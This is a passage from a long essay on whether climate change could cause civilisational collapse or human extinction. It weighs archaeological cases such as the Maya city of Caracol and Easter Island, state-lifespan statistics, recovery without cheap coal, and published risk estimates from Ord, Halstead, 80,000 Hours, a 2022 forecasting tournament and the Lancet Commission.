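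Scientists have intensively studied the direct harm from warming of up to about 4 °C, and their projections of harvests and deaths include no global catastrophe unless political systems also fail. Because this research is thorough, its failure to find a path from direct harm to catastrophe is real evidence against one. Research on great-power war, cascades and warming of 6 °C or more is so thin that finding no path there means very little.

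Impact studies also stop well short of conditions in which the last survivors, such as people on cool islands and high plateaus who could still fish or grow potatoes, would die out.

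## Collapse and recovery in past societies

Historians and archaeologists can study how whole societies broke down, which impact studies cannot show because no model simulates it convincingly. Kemp counts the Assyrian, Khmer and western Roman empires among dozens of states that drought or minor climate change seems to have helped destroy, and adds that many others survived similar stresses. These cases provide evidence about what makes a society vulnerable and whether people rebuild afterwards.

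### How archaeologists identify a collapse

To identify a collapse, archaeologists look for several changes close together in time. Builders stop putting up monuments, scribes stop writing, imported pottery disappears and families leave their houses. No single change is enough, because people who stop carving royal inscriptions may only have got rid of a king. The Maya of Central America stopped carving texts around AD 900, roughly when they left most of their large southern cities. Yet millions of people speak Mayan languages today, and *Maya Postclassic persistence in the Birds of Paradise Wetland Fields, Belize* (Sánchez-Morales, Beach and colleagues, 2026) documents one community that outlasted the cities.

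Researchers reconstruct past rainfall from lake mud, tree rings and stalagmites. A stalagmite grows in layers as water drips onto it, and the oxygen isotopes in each layer vary with the rainfall at the time. Researchers then compare the dates of droughts with the dates when people abandoned their settlements. Haldon, Mordechai and colleagues (2018) point out in *History meets palaeoscience* that studies of natural records nearly always link climate to society by timing alone.

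Written sources can date an event to within days, but excavation usually dates one only to within decades or a century, which makes it easy to match unrelated events. *An Archaeological Consideration of Long-Term Socioecological Dynamics on the Vaca Plateau, Belize* (Iannone, Chase and colleagues, 2016) reports drought peaks around AD 141, 517, 780, 910, 1074 and 1139, based on a stalagmite from Macal Chasm, a cave in Belize. If an archaeologist could date the end of a nearby town only to within 50 years, a date picked at random between AD 141 and 1139 would have a nearly even chance of matching one of these droughts.

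James, Carolin and colleagues (2025) used a detailed cave record to identify eight wet-season droughts of at least three years between 871 and 1021, one lasting 13 years, in *Classic Maya response to multiyear seasonal droughts in Northwest Yucatán, Mexico*. Uxmal and Chichén Itzá are both near the cave, but Uxmal declined much faster, according to Eos' *Major Droughts Coincided with Classic Maya Collapse*.

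Researchers also go wrong by choosing cases according to their outcome. If they start from famous collapses and look for a drought before each one, they will usually find one, but they will learn nothing about the droughts that did no lasting harm. A fair sample has to include societies that faced the same stress and survived.

### Caracol

Caracol, a Maya city in Belize, suits such a comparison because archaeologists have worked there since 1983 and Macal Chasm is only 15 kilometres away. About 100,000 people lived in the city in 650. It had no river or lake, so they stored rain in reservoirs. *Path Dependency in the Rise and Denouement of a Classic Maya City* (Chase and Chase, 2014) reports that they also covered more than 130 square kilometres with farming terraces.

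According to Kemp, Caracol went through two droughts of about equal severity. It survived the first with few signs of breakdown, but the second coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis. He thinks war and inequality had weakened the city by the time of the second. The dates from the cave and the excavations only partly fit this account.

| Period | Rainfall | Caracol |
|---|---|---|
| 490–580 | Drought, worst around 517 | Defeats the rival city of Tikal in 562 and keeps growing |
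| 754–798 | Droughts, worst around 780 | Building continues; a new elite raises monuments from 798 |
| 850–900 | Probably wetter | People leave the centre around 895 |
| 900–1150 | Dry, worst around 910, 1074 and 1139 | Little sign of occupation |

Caracol seems to have survived both the sixth- and eighth-century droughts. The centre emptied about a century after the second drought ended. Haldon and colleagues, whose paper Kemp cites, found no direct evidence of long-term drought at the site and think the city expanded at the height of each dry cycle.

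The argument that inequality contributed to Caracol's collapse rests on changes within the city. In its best years, most households had access to imported goods and to the same ritual items as the elite. The last rulers changed the policies behind this success and widened the gap between themselves and everyone else. War alone is a weaker explanation, because Caracol also fought during the sixth-century drought and grew richer by winning. Inequality and a losing war may well have caused the city's collapse, but the evidence comes from one sequence of events at one site.

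Drought may still have played a part. The dry peak around 910 came only 15 years after the estimated abandonment, so a small dating error would be enough to put the drought first. Iannone and colleagues suggest that such a drought, if it happened, may have helped end 1,500 years of settlement. They also argue that the terraces, which had made the city successful, locked it into one way of farming and left it vulnerable to new shocks.

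Two smaller towns nearby faced the same climate. Farming around Ixchel shrank during both droughts, and its people left between about 800 and 850. The rulers of Minanha built a large royal court around 750, just before the eighth-century drought, but early in the ninth century the royal courtyard was deliberately buried under five metres of rubble. Many of the poorest households left too. Families who held terraced land near year-round springs stayed, some for centuries. A drought's effect on a household evidently depended heavily on the household's access to land and water.

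### Poland and the Frankish empire

Poland withstood a worsening climate for generations before war overwhelmed it. According to Haldon and colleagues, its population grew steadily from the late Middle Ages until the mid-1600s, and its grain exports peaked in 1619, despite the cold and erratic springs of the Little Ice Age. Wars with Sweden, Russia, Transylvania and Turkey followed. The population fell by at least 30%, farmers worked far less land, and grain exports collapsed. Bad weather that the country had coped with in peacetime now combined with plague and famine.

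Charlemagne's Frankish empire, which covered much of western Europe, seems to have withstood a severe shock in 800. That summer was the coldest between the mid-sixth and early eleventh centuries, probably because of a volcanic eruption. Chroniclers mention frosts but no bad harvest. After a famine in the 790s, the government had passed laws against hoarding and profiteering, which may have helped. Haldon and colleagues also consider the possibility that the chroniclers left out a famine because the pope crowned Charlemagne emperor that year. Famine returned with a drought in 805.

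### Easter Island

Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, became the best-known warning about environmental collapse. In *Collapse* (2005), the geographer Jared Diamond argued that the islanders cut down all their trees, which eroded the soil and left them without wood for seagoing canoes. In his account, a population of perhaps 15,000 or more then crashed amid hunger and war, mostly before Europeans arrived in 1722.

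In 2024 J. Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues tested this story with the genomes of 15 islanders who had lived between about 1670 and 1950. After a severe population crash, the descendants of the few survivors share long identical stretches of DNA. The team found no sign of a crash in the 1600s. Their results fit a small population that grew steadily from the 13th century until the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raiders carried off many islanders and smallpox killed most of the rest. Only about 110 people remained in 1877.

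Another team, led by Dylan Davis, used satellite images to map the stone-covered gardens where the islanders grew sweet potatoes. The gardens covered about 0.76 square kilometres, far less than earlier estimates, and could have supported around 4,000 people. That is close to what European visitors estimated, so a collapse from 15,000 people may never have happened.

The genetic method could miss a small or brief fall in population, and the islanders did lose their forest, partly because of the rats they brought. But the story of a population crash assumed a peak population that nobody had counted. Writers looking for a small model of the Earth had reason to want the story to be true, and it lasted for decades on very little evidence.

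### How long states last

Case studies cannot show how often states fail, so some researchers have compiled lists of states. In 2011 Samuel Arbesman, a complexity scientist, examined 41 empires that existed between 3000 BC and AD 600. They lasted about 220 years on average, and an old empire was no more likely to end in a given year than a young one. The exponential survival formula that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues applied to extinction therefore fits these empires too, with a yearly risk of one divided by the average lifespan. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) found the same pattern among 168 empires, which lasted 298 years on average. At that average, the yearly risk is about 0.3%, and roughly 3.5% of empires would last 1,000 years.

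In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues used survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. They calculated what share of the states that reached each age then ended. Across 324 premodern states, this risk rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. They suggest that environmental damage, inequality, growing complexity and rulers who extract too much may weaken states over time. One of them, the archaeologist Tim Kohler, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that whether droughts and other disasters trigger collapse depends on a society's internal condition.

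The choice of states may explain part of the disagreement. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) sets out the rules for the main database, which require a state to have institutions that can function without relying on a ruler's charisma. This excludes some states that ended when their founders died, which makes young states look safer. The database also leaves out Venice and Elam, an ancient kingdom in Iran, partly because of uncertain dates or doubtful statehood. Both are among the five longest-lived entries in Ciliberti's list, and omitting them makes old states look more fragile.

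Ciliberti's evidence for constant risk also has a weakness, because he used the same data to set the average and to test the fit, which makes a good match more likely. It is plausible that states age, but neither side has settled the question.

These statistics are also a poor measure of collapse. Kemp warns that an end date may mark the ruin of a whole society or merely a change of dynasty. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge has also coded the data under a stricter definition, in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years. Chinese dynasties rarely outlasted 300 years, yet Chinese farming, writing and cities continued from one to the next. If states lasted as long as Ciliberti's average, a civilisation would have to survive the end of more than 3,000 successive states to last a million years.

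### Kemp's *Goliath's Curse*

In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp builds a general theory of collapse from this history. He uses "Goliath" to mean a society in which a few people dominate the rest by controlling their labour and resources. He argues that Goliaths arose where rulers could seize and store food such as grain, a minority could monopolise weapons, and people could not easily leave the land. In his account, elites then competed for wealth and status, took more from everyone else, and left their societies too weak to withstand drought, disease or invasion.

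Kemp also argues that collapse often benefited ordinary people, who escaped taxes and forced labour. He cites skeletons suggesting that people grew taller after the western Roman Empire fell. He does not expect a modern collapse to bring such benefits, because states now have nuclear weapons, few people in rich countries can feed themselves, and the climate is changing faster than it did in past crises. To reduce the danger, he recommends much deeper democracy and limits on wealth.

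The theory fits Caracol's last century fairly well, but his database cannot test it. The database, as published in 2024, recorded when states ended but not why. Highly unequal states also lasted for centuries, so a proper test would have to compare inequality in states that fell and states that survived the same shocks. Few ancient societies left enough evidence for that comparison.

The claim that collapse helped ordinary people is also open to dispute. Bryan Ward-Perkins's *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005) showed that good pottery, tiled roofs and coins became scarce in much of the former western empire, and that cattle became smaller. Taller human skeletons from after the collapse may partly reflect lower population density, which left more land and meat for each survivor. That benefit was real, but it followed many deaths and a fall in births.

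### Recovery after great losses of life

Historians can also measure recovery by how long a population took to return to its earlier size. The figures in the table are rounded, and those for the Americas are especially uncertain.

| Event | Approximate loss | Time to regain earlier population |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death, Europe, 1347–1351 | 30–50% | 150–200 years |
| Black Death and later plagues, England | 50% or more | Nearly 300 years |
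| European conquest, the Americas, from 1492 | 90% by 1600 | About 350 years, largely through immigration and slavery |
| Thirty Years' War, German lands, 1618–1648 | 15–35% | 50–100 years |
| Famine and emigration, Ireland, 1845–1851 | 20–25% | Not yet regained |
| Slave raids and smallpox, Easter Island, 1862–1877 | Over 95% | More than a century |

The Black Death killed perhaps 10% to 20% of the world's population, probably the largest share lost to any event in recorded history. European states, universities, the Church and long-distance trade all survived it. England's population recovered slowly, more because of repeated plagues and late marriage than because of an inability to produce food, and real wages roughly doubled in the following century.

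The conquest of the Americas is a much worse precedent. Epidemics came with war, enslavement and the seizure of land, and most of the societies that existed in 1492 did not recover as independent societies. Population totals do not show this, because the people who refilled the continents were largely newcomers.

A population that loses a fraction *x* and then grows at a steady yearly rate *g* takes about ln(1 ÷ (1 − *x*)) ÷ *g* years to recover. At 1% a year, which is fast for a farming society, recovery takes about 230 years after a 90% loss and about 460 years after a 99% loss. Both periods span several lifetimes but are less than 0.05% of a million years.

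### The case that a collapsed world would rebuild

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that civilisation would probably recover even from a catastrophe that killed 99% of people. About 80 million would remain, roughly as many as were alive 4,000 years ago. Unlike people then, they would have modern crop varieties, libraries, tools and the knowledge that electricity and vaccines are possible. He also points out that Hiroshima was rebuilding within days of the atomic bomb and had regained its population by 1958.

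In 2020 Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, examined whether humanity would go extinct after catastrophes that killed 50%, 90% or 99.99% of people, the last two with heavy damage to infrastructure and the climate. She reasoned that survivors would be scattered across many places and would inherit food stocks, which would last longer with fewer people to eat them, giving survivors time to relearn farming or fishing. Even in the worst case, which would leave about 800,000 people today, she thought extinction within a generation fairly unlikely. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on existential risk, similarly argued in 2023 that a global collapse would probably not be permanent.

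These arguments are strongest on bare survival, because people already live in almost every environment on land and farming began independently in several parts of the world. Recovery of industry is harder to judge because the Industrial Revolution began only once, in Britain, and other countries copied it. One case is not enough to tell whether industry was a likely result of ten thousand years of farming or a lucky one. Hiroshima's recovery is also weak evidence that industry would return after a wider collapse, because the city belonged to a country that still had factories, farms and trading partners.

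### The case that it might not

Survivors of a collapse later this century would face a hotter and less stable climate, a latent risk that Kemp and colleagues warn about. Farming appeared only after the last ice age, when the climate became steadier. A warm world could still support crops in many places, but people might have to move and learn to farm unfamiliar land.

Skills can disappear as well. After the palace societies of Greece collapsed around 1200 BC, the Greeks lost their script, which almost no one but palace clerks had used, and did not write again for about four centuries. Modern engineering also depends on specialists, many of whom know things they have never written down. Books are far more numerous now, though, and hundreds of millions of people farm small plots, often with little machinery.

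The most distinctive argument against recovery is that survivors would lack cheap fossil fuels, as they do in Kemp's hypothetical chain of disasters. Early industry needed coal because wood could not supply enough heat. Britain mined about 60 million tonnes of coal in 1850. A tonne of coal gives about as much heat as two tonnes of dry wood, and a hectare of managed woodland yields perhaps five tonnes of wood a year. Replacing that coal with wood would have taken 24 million hectares of woodland, slightly more than the area of Great Britain.

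British miners began where coal seams reached the surface. Deeper pits flooded, and from 1712 steam engines pumped them out. Those engines turned only about 1% of the heat in their fuel into useful work, but were worth running because coal at the pithead was almost free. The engines made more coal available, and cheaper coal encouraged people to build better engines. Survivors of a collapse who had to start with deep seams might never get this process going.

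Britain has used up most of its easy coal, but other countries have not. US government figures imply that surface mines in the United States could still recover about 95 billion tonnes, while the world burned only about 20 billion tonnes before 1900. Much of the American coal gives less heat per tonne, but together it could still provide three or four times as much heat as all the coal burned before 1900.

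Much "surface" coal lies under tens of metres of earth and rock, which mining companies remove with enormous machines. The largest deposits are in Wyoming and Montana, far from any port, and most of that coal is unsuitable for making coke, the fuel that blast furnaces use to smelt iron. Some seams would remain exposed in abandoned pits, at least until the pits flooded. Survivors could probably extract enough coal to run a modest industry, but mining it would be much harder than it was for Britain's early miners.

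At the current rate of surface mining, the 95 billion tonnes of coal would last about three centuries. Coal takes millions of years to form, so a civilisation that collapsed 10,000 years from now might find none within reach if mining had continued. MacAskill treats this as a reason to leave coal in the ground.

There are routes to industry that don't depend on fossil fuels. Brazilian companies still make some of their iron with charcoal from plantations, and Norway built much of its early heavy industry on hydropower. The science writer Lewis Dartnell concluded in a 2015 essay that restarting industry without fossil fuels would be difficult and slow but probably possible. Countries with large forests, few people and good rivers would have the best chance.

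The loss of rich ores seems a smaller obstacle, because most of the metal is still above ground. Melting scrap aluminium takes about 5% of the energy needed to make it from ore, and copper wire is far richer in metal than any copper ore. But exposed steel rusts, so survivors would benefit most if they recovered within a few centuries. The loss of coal and rich ores would probably delay recovery rather than prevent it, but the delay would grow with each successive collapse.

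### From farming societies to a connected world

Most past collapses happened in societies where the great majority of people farmed. When a state fell, farmers lost protection and markets but usually kept their fields, seed and skills. About a quarter of the world's workers still farm, but in many rich countries the share is below 3%, and those farmers depend on diesel, fertiliser and spare parts. The countries that now seem best protected against climate change may therefore lose the most if trade breaks down.

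Modern societies also have defences that Caracol and Poland lacked, such as drought forecasts, grain shipments between continents and smallpox vaccines. A regional drought that would have destroyed a premodern kingdom may now only raise prices, so how often ancient states failed is a poor guide to how often modern ones will. The ways inequality and war made droughts worse seem more likely to apply today. Marten Scheffer, quoted by Washington State University, says perceived unfairness and scarcity, made worse by extreme weather, could still lead to violence.

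History is least informative about a global collapse, because survivors of regional collapses could learn from their neighbours. The Greeks regained writing by adapting the alphabet of the Phoenicians, a trading people from what is now Lebanon. After a worldwide collapse, survivors would have to learn from books and from whichever regions had fared best. Nobody has tried to restart an industrial economy that way.

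## Probability estimates from experts and forecasters

No study traces a complete path from environmental damage to extinction, so any estimate of its probability relies partly on judgement. The published estimates for climate change differ by a factor of about a hundred, partly because researchers disagree about the danger and partly because they estimated different events over different periods.

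### The published figures

In *The Precipice*, Ord gave climate change a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a hundred years, and gave all other environmental damage the same figure. He dates a slow disaster by its point of no return, so emissions this century that made a catastrophe in the next unavoidable would count. These are his personal degrees of belief, and he expects them to be right only to within a factor of about three. Five years earlier, in a report for the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish charity, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gave extreme climate change a 1 in 10,000 chance of permanently ending civilisation over 200 years.

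80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, thinks it is close to impossible for climate change to cause extinction directly. It guesses that climate change adds about 1 in 1,000 to the existential risk from other causes.

The lowest figures come from *Climate Change & Longtermism* (Halstead 2023), a review of climate risk that first appeared in 2022.

| Source | Event | Period | Probability | Method |
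|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | Extinction or permanent collapse from extreme climate change | 200 years | 1 in 10,000 | Reading of earlier assessments |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from climate change | Point of no return within 100 years | 1 in 1,000 | Personal judgement |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from other environmental damage | Point of no return within 100 years | 1 in 1,000 | Personal judgement |
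| 80,000 Hours, 2022 | Climate change's contribution to other existential risks | None given with the figure | About 1 in 1,000 | Staff judgement |
| Halstead, 2022 | Extinction from the direct effects of climate change | All time | Below 1 in 100,000 | Several simple models |
| Halstead, 2022 | Existential catastrophe through indirect effects | None given with the figure | Best guess 1 in 100,000; hard to push above 1 in 1,000 | Model of great-power war |

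The estimates in these rows cover different outcomes and periods, so they aren't directly comparable. If climate change permanently reduced all of humanity to a million people in poverty, Ord would count that as an existential catastrophe, but Halstead's direct estimate, which covers only extinction, would not include it. The period matters even more. A one-off risk of 1 in 1,000 leaves a 99.9% chance of survival, whereas the same risk in every century for a million years leaves about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving. Climate change is closer to a one-off risk, since people can burn fossil fuels only once.

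Ord has become more hopeful since 2020. In a 2024 talk he said that lower expected emissions and a narrower range for climate sensitivity had reduced the danger.

### Halstead's direct estimate

For climate change to kill everyone directly, people would have to emit an enormous amount of carbon, the climate would have to respond strongly, and the resulting heat and hunger would have to kill even the last survivors. The chance of this is the product of those three probabilities. Halstead built several models of the direct risk and struggled to get a risk above 1 in 100,000 from any of them.

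His published figures supply the middle term. If people burned all the recoverable fossil fuel, there would be a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5 °C of warming. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of burning it all is 1%, and call the chance that such heat would cause extinction *p*:

direct risk = 0.01 × 1/6 × *p*

The total stays below 1 in 100,000 only if *p* is below about 1 in 170. If the chance of burning everything were 10%, *p* would have to be below about 1 in 1,700. The low total therefore depends heavily on confidence that some people would survive even an extremely hot world.

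80,000 Hours gives reasons for that confidence by considering a world about 13 °C warmer, roughly what it expects if all the fuel burned and low clouds then broke up. Outdoor work would be impossible for most of the year in the tropics, and for around half the year in regions that are now temperate. Warming of more than 10 °C would probably destroy farming in India. If all the polar ice eventually melted, the sea would rise by up to 80 metres and flood fifty of the world's major cities, but most land would stay dry. One expert it consulted guessed that 13 °C of warming would kill hundreds of millions of people.

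That is far from everyone, and the argument that cool places would remain seems sound. But Halstead acknowledges that researchers have not studied the effects of such extreme warming, and one expert's guess about them is not enough to tell whether *p* is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

The calculation also depends on how much carbon can be mined. 80,000 Hours estimates that releasing three trillion tonnes of carbon would raise atmospheric carbon dioxide to about 2,000 ppm, below the 3,000 ppm or more needed for a runaway greenhouse. If miners could reach much more than three trillion tonnes, that margin would shrink or disappear.

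Even if the heat killed nobody, people would live in an extreme greenhouse climate for thousands of years. Halstead thinks this would prolong the "time of perils", when humanity can destroy itself but lacks the political institutions to control its weapons. A model of extinction from heat and hunger does not include this danger.

### Halstead's indirect estimate

Halstead's analysis of indirect risk concentrates on war between major powers, because they have the most destructive weapons. This kind of calculation multiplies the chance of such a war, the proportion by which climate change raises that chance, and the chance that the war would be an existential catastrophe. The totals in the table are Halstead's, and the other values are illustrative.

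| | Best guess | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a great-power war | 40% | 40% |
| Proportional increase caused by climate change | 1% | 10% |
| Chance that the war is an existential catastrophe | 1 in 400 | 1 in 40 |
| Indirect risk | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The first value is plausible. Halstead cites August 2022 forecasts from Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict events, that put the chance of war between the United States and China before 2035 at 16%, and between the United States and Russia before 2050 at 25%. He cautions that the site's definition of war may not match the ordinary one.

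The second value matters most. Halstead thinks it is small because great-power wars mostly result from territorial disputes, shifts in relative power and misjudgements of a rival's strength. China's claim to Taiwan, for example, has very little to do with the climate. He also expects 4 °C of warming to affect the US and Chinese economies only slightly, so it would hardly change the balance of power between them.

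Climate change could still lead to conflict between states by making civil war more common. Halstead cites a 2008 study by Kristian Gleditsch, Idean Salehyan and Kenneth Schultz, who found that a civil war raises the chance of a military dispute between two states by 50% to 80%. If a country spends 20% of its years in civil war and climate change raises that to 22%, its disputes with other states become only about 1% more frequent, using the middle of that range. If climate change doubled its years of civil war, the increase would be about 12%. Most disputes also stop short of war.

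Refugees might have a stronger effect. In a separate study, Salehyan put the risk of a dispute between two neighbouring non-democracies at around 1.2%, and found that 100,000 refugees crossing the border added about one percentage point. Halstead replies that most people displaced by environmental disasters stay in their own country and move only temporarily.

Halstead gives good reasons to expect a small effect for the United States, China and Russia, but his reasons are weaker for India and Pakistan, as he accepts. The total also depends on beliefs unrelated to climate. Someone who agreed with his other best guesses but thought that one great-power war in ten would permanently ruin humanity would get an indirect risk of 1 in 2,500.

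Halstead warns that his model may give a false impression of precision, because hardly anyone has studied many of the quantities in it. He published it anyway because it lets people see exactly where they disagree. His estimate deserves little trust, particularly since a model of war leaves out routes such as a failed recovery from another disaster.

### What a small number leaves out

Bostrom's warning that the analysis behind a tiny estimate may be wrong applies directly to Halstead's figures. Let *r* be the calculated risk, *e* the chance that the calculation contains a serious mistake, and *q* the risk if it does:

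overall risk = (1 − *e*) × *r* + *e* × *q*

If *e* and *q* are both 1%, the possibility of a mistake adds 1 in 10,000 to the estimated risk. The table applies the formula to a calculated risk of 1 in 100,000.

| Chance of a serious mistake | Risk if there is one | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 9,100 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 9,200 |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |

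Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out this argument in 2010. Careful experts do make this kind of mistake. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not react.

This argument has limits, because most mistakes Halstead could have made about harvests or sea level would leave extinction almost as unlikely as before. Only a few errors would matter, such as missing a feedback strong enough to make the whole planet too hot for people to survive. The geological record is evidence against such a feedback, since the Earth has been far hotter without losing its mammals. For direct extinction, a *q* of 1 in 1,000 therefore seems more reasonable than 1 in 100. Even so, a 10% chance of a serious mistake brings the overall risk to about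 1 in 9,200, so "below 1 in 100,000" looks too confident.

Model error also affects estimates for every other hazard. It raises the smallest estimates by the largest proportion, so it narrows the gap between climate change and larger risks without closing it.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

A group whose members argue with one another might make better estimates than one researcher. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded, ran a tournament for 89 "superforecasters" and 80 experts. In earlier research with funding from US intelligence, Tetlock had found that a small group of volunteers consistently predicted events more accurately than their peers, and he called them superforecasters.

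Participants in the 2022 tournament made forecasts alone, then worked in teams. The organisers later merged teams of superforecasters with teams of experts, and the participants tried to persuade one another. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in time to pay a prize, so the organisers rewarded people for accurately predicting what other participants would forecast.

The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The table gives the median answers, and the expert answers for each separate cause come from specialists in that cause.

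| Extinction by 2100 from | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Artificial intelligence | 0.4% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Engineered germs | 0.01% | 1% |
| Climate change | No estimate | No estimate |

Some questions covered climate topics such as future temperatures and clean energy, but the published results contain no separate estimate of extinction from climate change. Participants could include that risk in their estimates of extinction from any cause. The superforecasters' figures for the three named causes add up to about half of their 1% total. The remaining 0.5% or so is not an estimate of the risk from climate change, or even an upper limit on it, because medians of different questions need not add up.

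The tournament also asked about catastrophes that would kill at least 10% of the world's people within five years. The superforecasters put the chance of one by 2100 at 9%, and the experts put it at 20%. The five-year limit suits wars and pandemics, but a series of famines that killed 800 million people over 30 years might not count.

Months of debate barely narrowed the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates. It is unclear which group to trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a year or so, not on estimating tiny probabilities over most of a century. The experts may have shared an outlook, since about 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. On the questions that had resolved by 2025, the institute found the two groups about equally accurate.

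Ranking hazards with estimates from different sources can be misleading. 80,000 Hours believes climate change is less than a tenth as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. But it thinks all these risks are larger than the superforecasters do, so its figure of 1 in 1,000 for climate change is higher than their figure for nuclear war. Using those two figures would rank climate change as the greater risk. A comparison between hazards is meaningful only if the same people estimated both using the same definitions.

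### The Lancet Commission's classification

The Lancet Commission relied partly on the tournament to assess dangers with no historical record. According to Anderson, the Commission's report cites the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.4% chance of extinction caused by AI and the specialists' estimate of 3%.

According to the World Health Summit, the Commission arranged threats in a pyramid. The top tier, for threats that could cause human extinction by 2100, contains only the malicious use of AI and nuclear war with famine. Climate change is in the tier below, alongside obesity, air pollution and 12 others.

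*Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026) quotes a passage on nuclear war in which the Commission cites as evidence the superforecasters' judgement that nuclear conflict could cause human extinction. The Commission also cites 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, and describes how a nuclear famine would reach regions far from the fighting. Climate change has no comparable record of near misses, and the tournament produced no extinction estimate for it.

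The Commission also left out dangers that could in principle cause extinction. Dockrill reports that it excluded asteroids and supervolcanoes because they are so unlikely this century, and "mirror life" (hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules) because nobody has made any and it is too early to quantify the danger.

These choices imply a rough cut-off. The superforecasters' estimate of about 1 in 1,400 for nuclear war was high enough, while Ord's estimate of about 1 in 10,000 per century for supervolcanoes would presumably have been too low. Halstead's direct estimate for climate change falls well below the cut-off. Ord's 1 in 1,000 is above it, but also covers catastrophes short of extinction. The Commission's classification is therefore weak evidence that climate change could not cause extinction by 2100. It mostly reflects the lack of an estimate from the sources the Commission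 used, and a deadline that suits sudden disasters better than slow ones.

Cribb, a science writer, describes climate change as a third extinction risk that the Commission expects to become serious only after 2100. He doesn't quote the Commission on this, and neither Anderson nor Dockrill reports it. The Commission's calculations cover 2025 to 2100, so they neither support nor contradict a claim about later centuries. The idea is reasonable, since both the warming and the fuel supply could outlast this century, but no numerical estimate supports it.

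### Kemp's objections

Kemp rejects such estimates on more basic grounds. He considers definitions of existential catastrophe vague and value-laden, a criticism that applies to both Ord's figures and Halstead's indirect one. The tournament's threshold of 5,000 survivors avoids this problem but excludes every outcome in which more people survive.

He also objects that researchers estimate one hazard at a time. Halstead's indirect model does include an interaction between climate change and war, but Kemp is concerned about many weak effects acting together. Suppose climate change makes every other existential risk this century 1% larger. Ord puts the total at 1 in 6, so the increase would be 1 in 600. On the superforecasters' total of 1%, it would be 1 in 10,000. People who think humanity is already in great danger therefore have more reason to worry about anything that makes the world less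 stable.

This is a problem for Halstead, who thinks the risks from AI, engineered germs and nuclear war are much higher than most people recognise. If Ord's total is right, Halstead's best guess of 1 in 100,000 means climate change raises the overall risk by only 0.006%. He could reply that most of Ord's total comes from AI and engineered pandemics, which a hotter climate would hardly affect. But the total without those two is still roughly 1 in 20, and 1% of that is 1 in 2,000, which is 50 times his best guess.

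But nobody has shown that 1% is the right figure, and the true one could be far smaller. Climate damage might even reduce some risks, for example by slowing the growth that pays for dangerous technology. Kemp's objection is a strong reason not to treat 1 in 100,000 as a finding, but it doesn't establish a higher number. Indirect risk is therefore uncertain across at least the hundredfold range that Halstead gives. Kemp and colleagues call collapse and extinction from climate change a "dangerously underexplored topic", which fairly describes the evidence in Halstead's model.

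### Do longtermists play down climate change?

Émile Torres, co-author of the history *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, accuses longtermists of playing down climate change. Part of the charge is ethical. If the loss of humanity's long-term potential matters vastly more than anything else, then a disaster that kills hundreds of millions of people, most of them poor, can look minor as long as humanity recovers. The book's title comes from Bostrom, who wrote that even the worst wars and epidemics were "mere ripples" compared with the whole of human history.

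In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill wrote that even 15 °C of warming would not pass lethal limits for crops in most regions. Torres asked climate scientists about this claim for a 2022 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and reported that several rejected it. Even if MacAskill is right about crops, 15 °C of warming would bring most of the places where people now live to the limit of what the human body can survive outdoors. MacAskill's sentence shows how a claim about bare survival can sound reassuring even when it describes conditions in which enormous numbers of people would die.

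Halstead answers that he was instead asking where one more person or dollar would do the most good, given what society already spends. He estimates that society spends about $1 trillion a year on climate change and that philanthropists give about $10 billion, while the other global risks get a tiny fraction of that. He wants those risks to receive comparable attention without climate change receiving less. He also helped set up a fund that has sent millions of dollars to climate charities. He maintains that his ranking would be the same for someone who cared only about people alive today.

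The arithmetic behind this reply usually assumes that doubling the spending on any problem removes about the same proportion of the risk. The good an extra dollar does is then proportional to the size of the risk divided by current spending. If a risk exactly as large as climate change attracted $1 billion a year, compared with 80,000 Hours' lower estimate of $640 billion a year for climate spending, an extra dollar on the neglected risk would do 640 times as much good. Halstead's ranking could therefore still hold even if his probabilities were too low by a factor of a hundred.

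Halstead's argument supports the ranking well, but not the probabilities. It also treats climate spending as one pool. Most of the money pays for things like solar farms, power lines and electric cars, and very little goes to research on warming above 4 °C or on how such warming might interact with war and famine. By Halstead's test, an extra dollar for that research might do a great deal of good.

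Halstead also argues that other dangers have indirect effects, so counting them does not favour climate change in particular. For example, cheaper biotechnology could let small groups build weapons of mass destruction, which would upset economies and alliances long before anyone used one. He generally expects greater direct risks to have greater indirect effects too. He is right that a fair comparison has to count indirect effects on both sides, but the link between direct risks and indirect effects is only a rule of thumb. Poverty and corrupt government pose no direct risk of extinction, but they probably make many other risks worse.

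## Theories of what a million-year horizon asks for

Most published estimates of existential risk cover the next century or two. To last a million years, humanity would have to survive 10,000 centuries, so a risk that is small in each century can become large over the whole period.

### How low the risk must be

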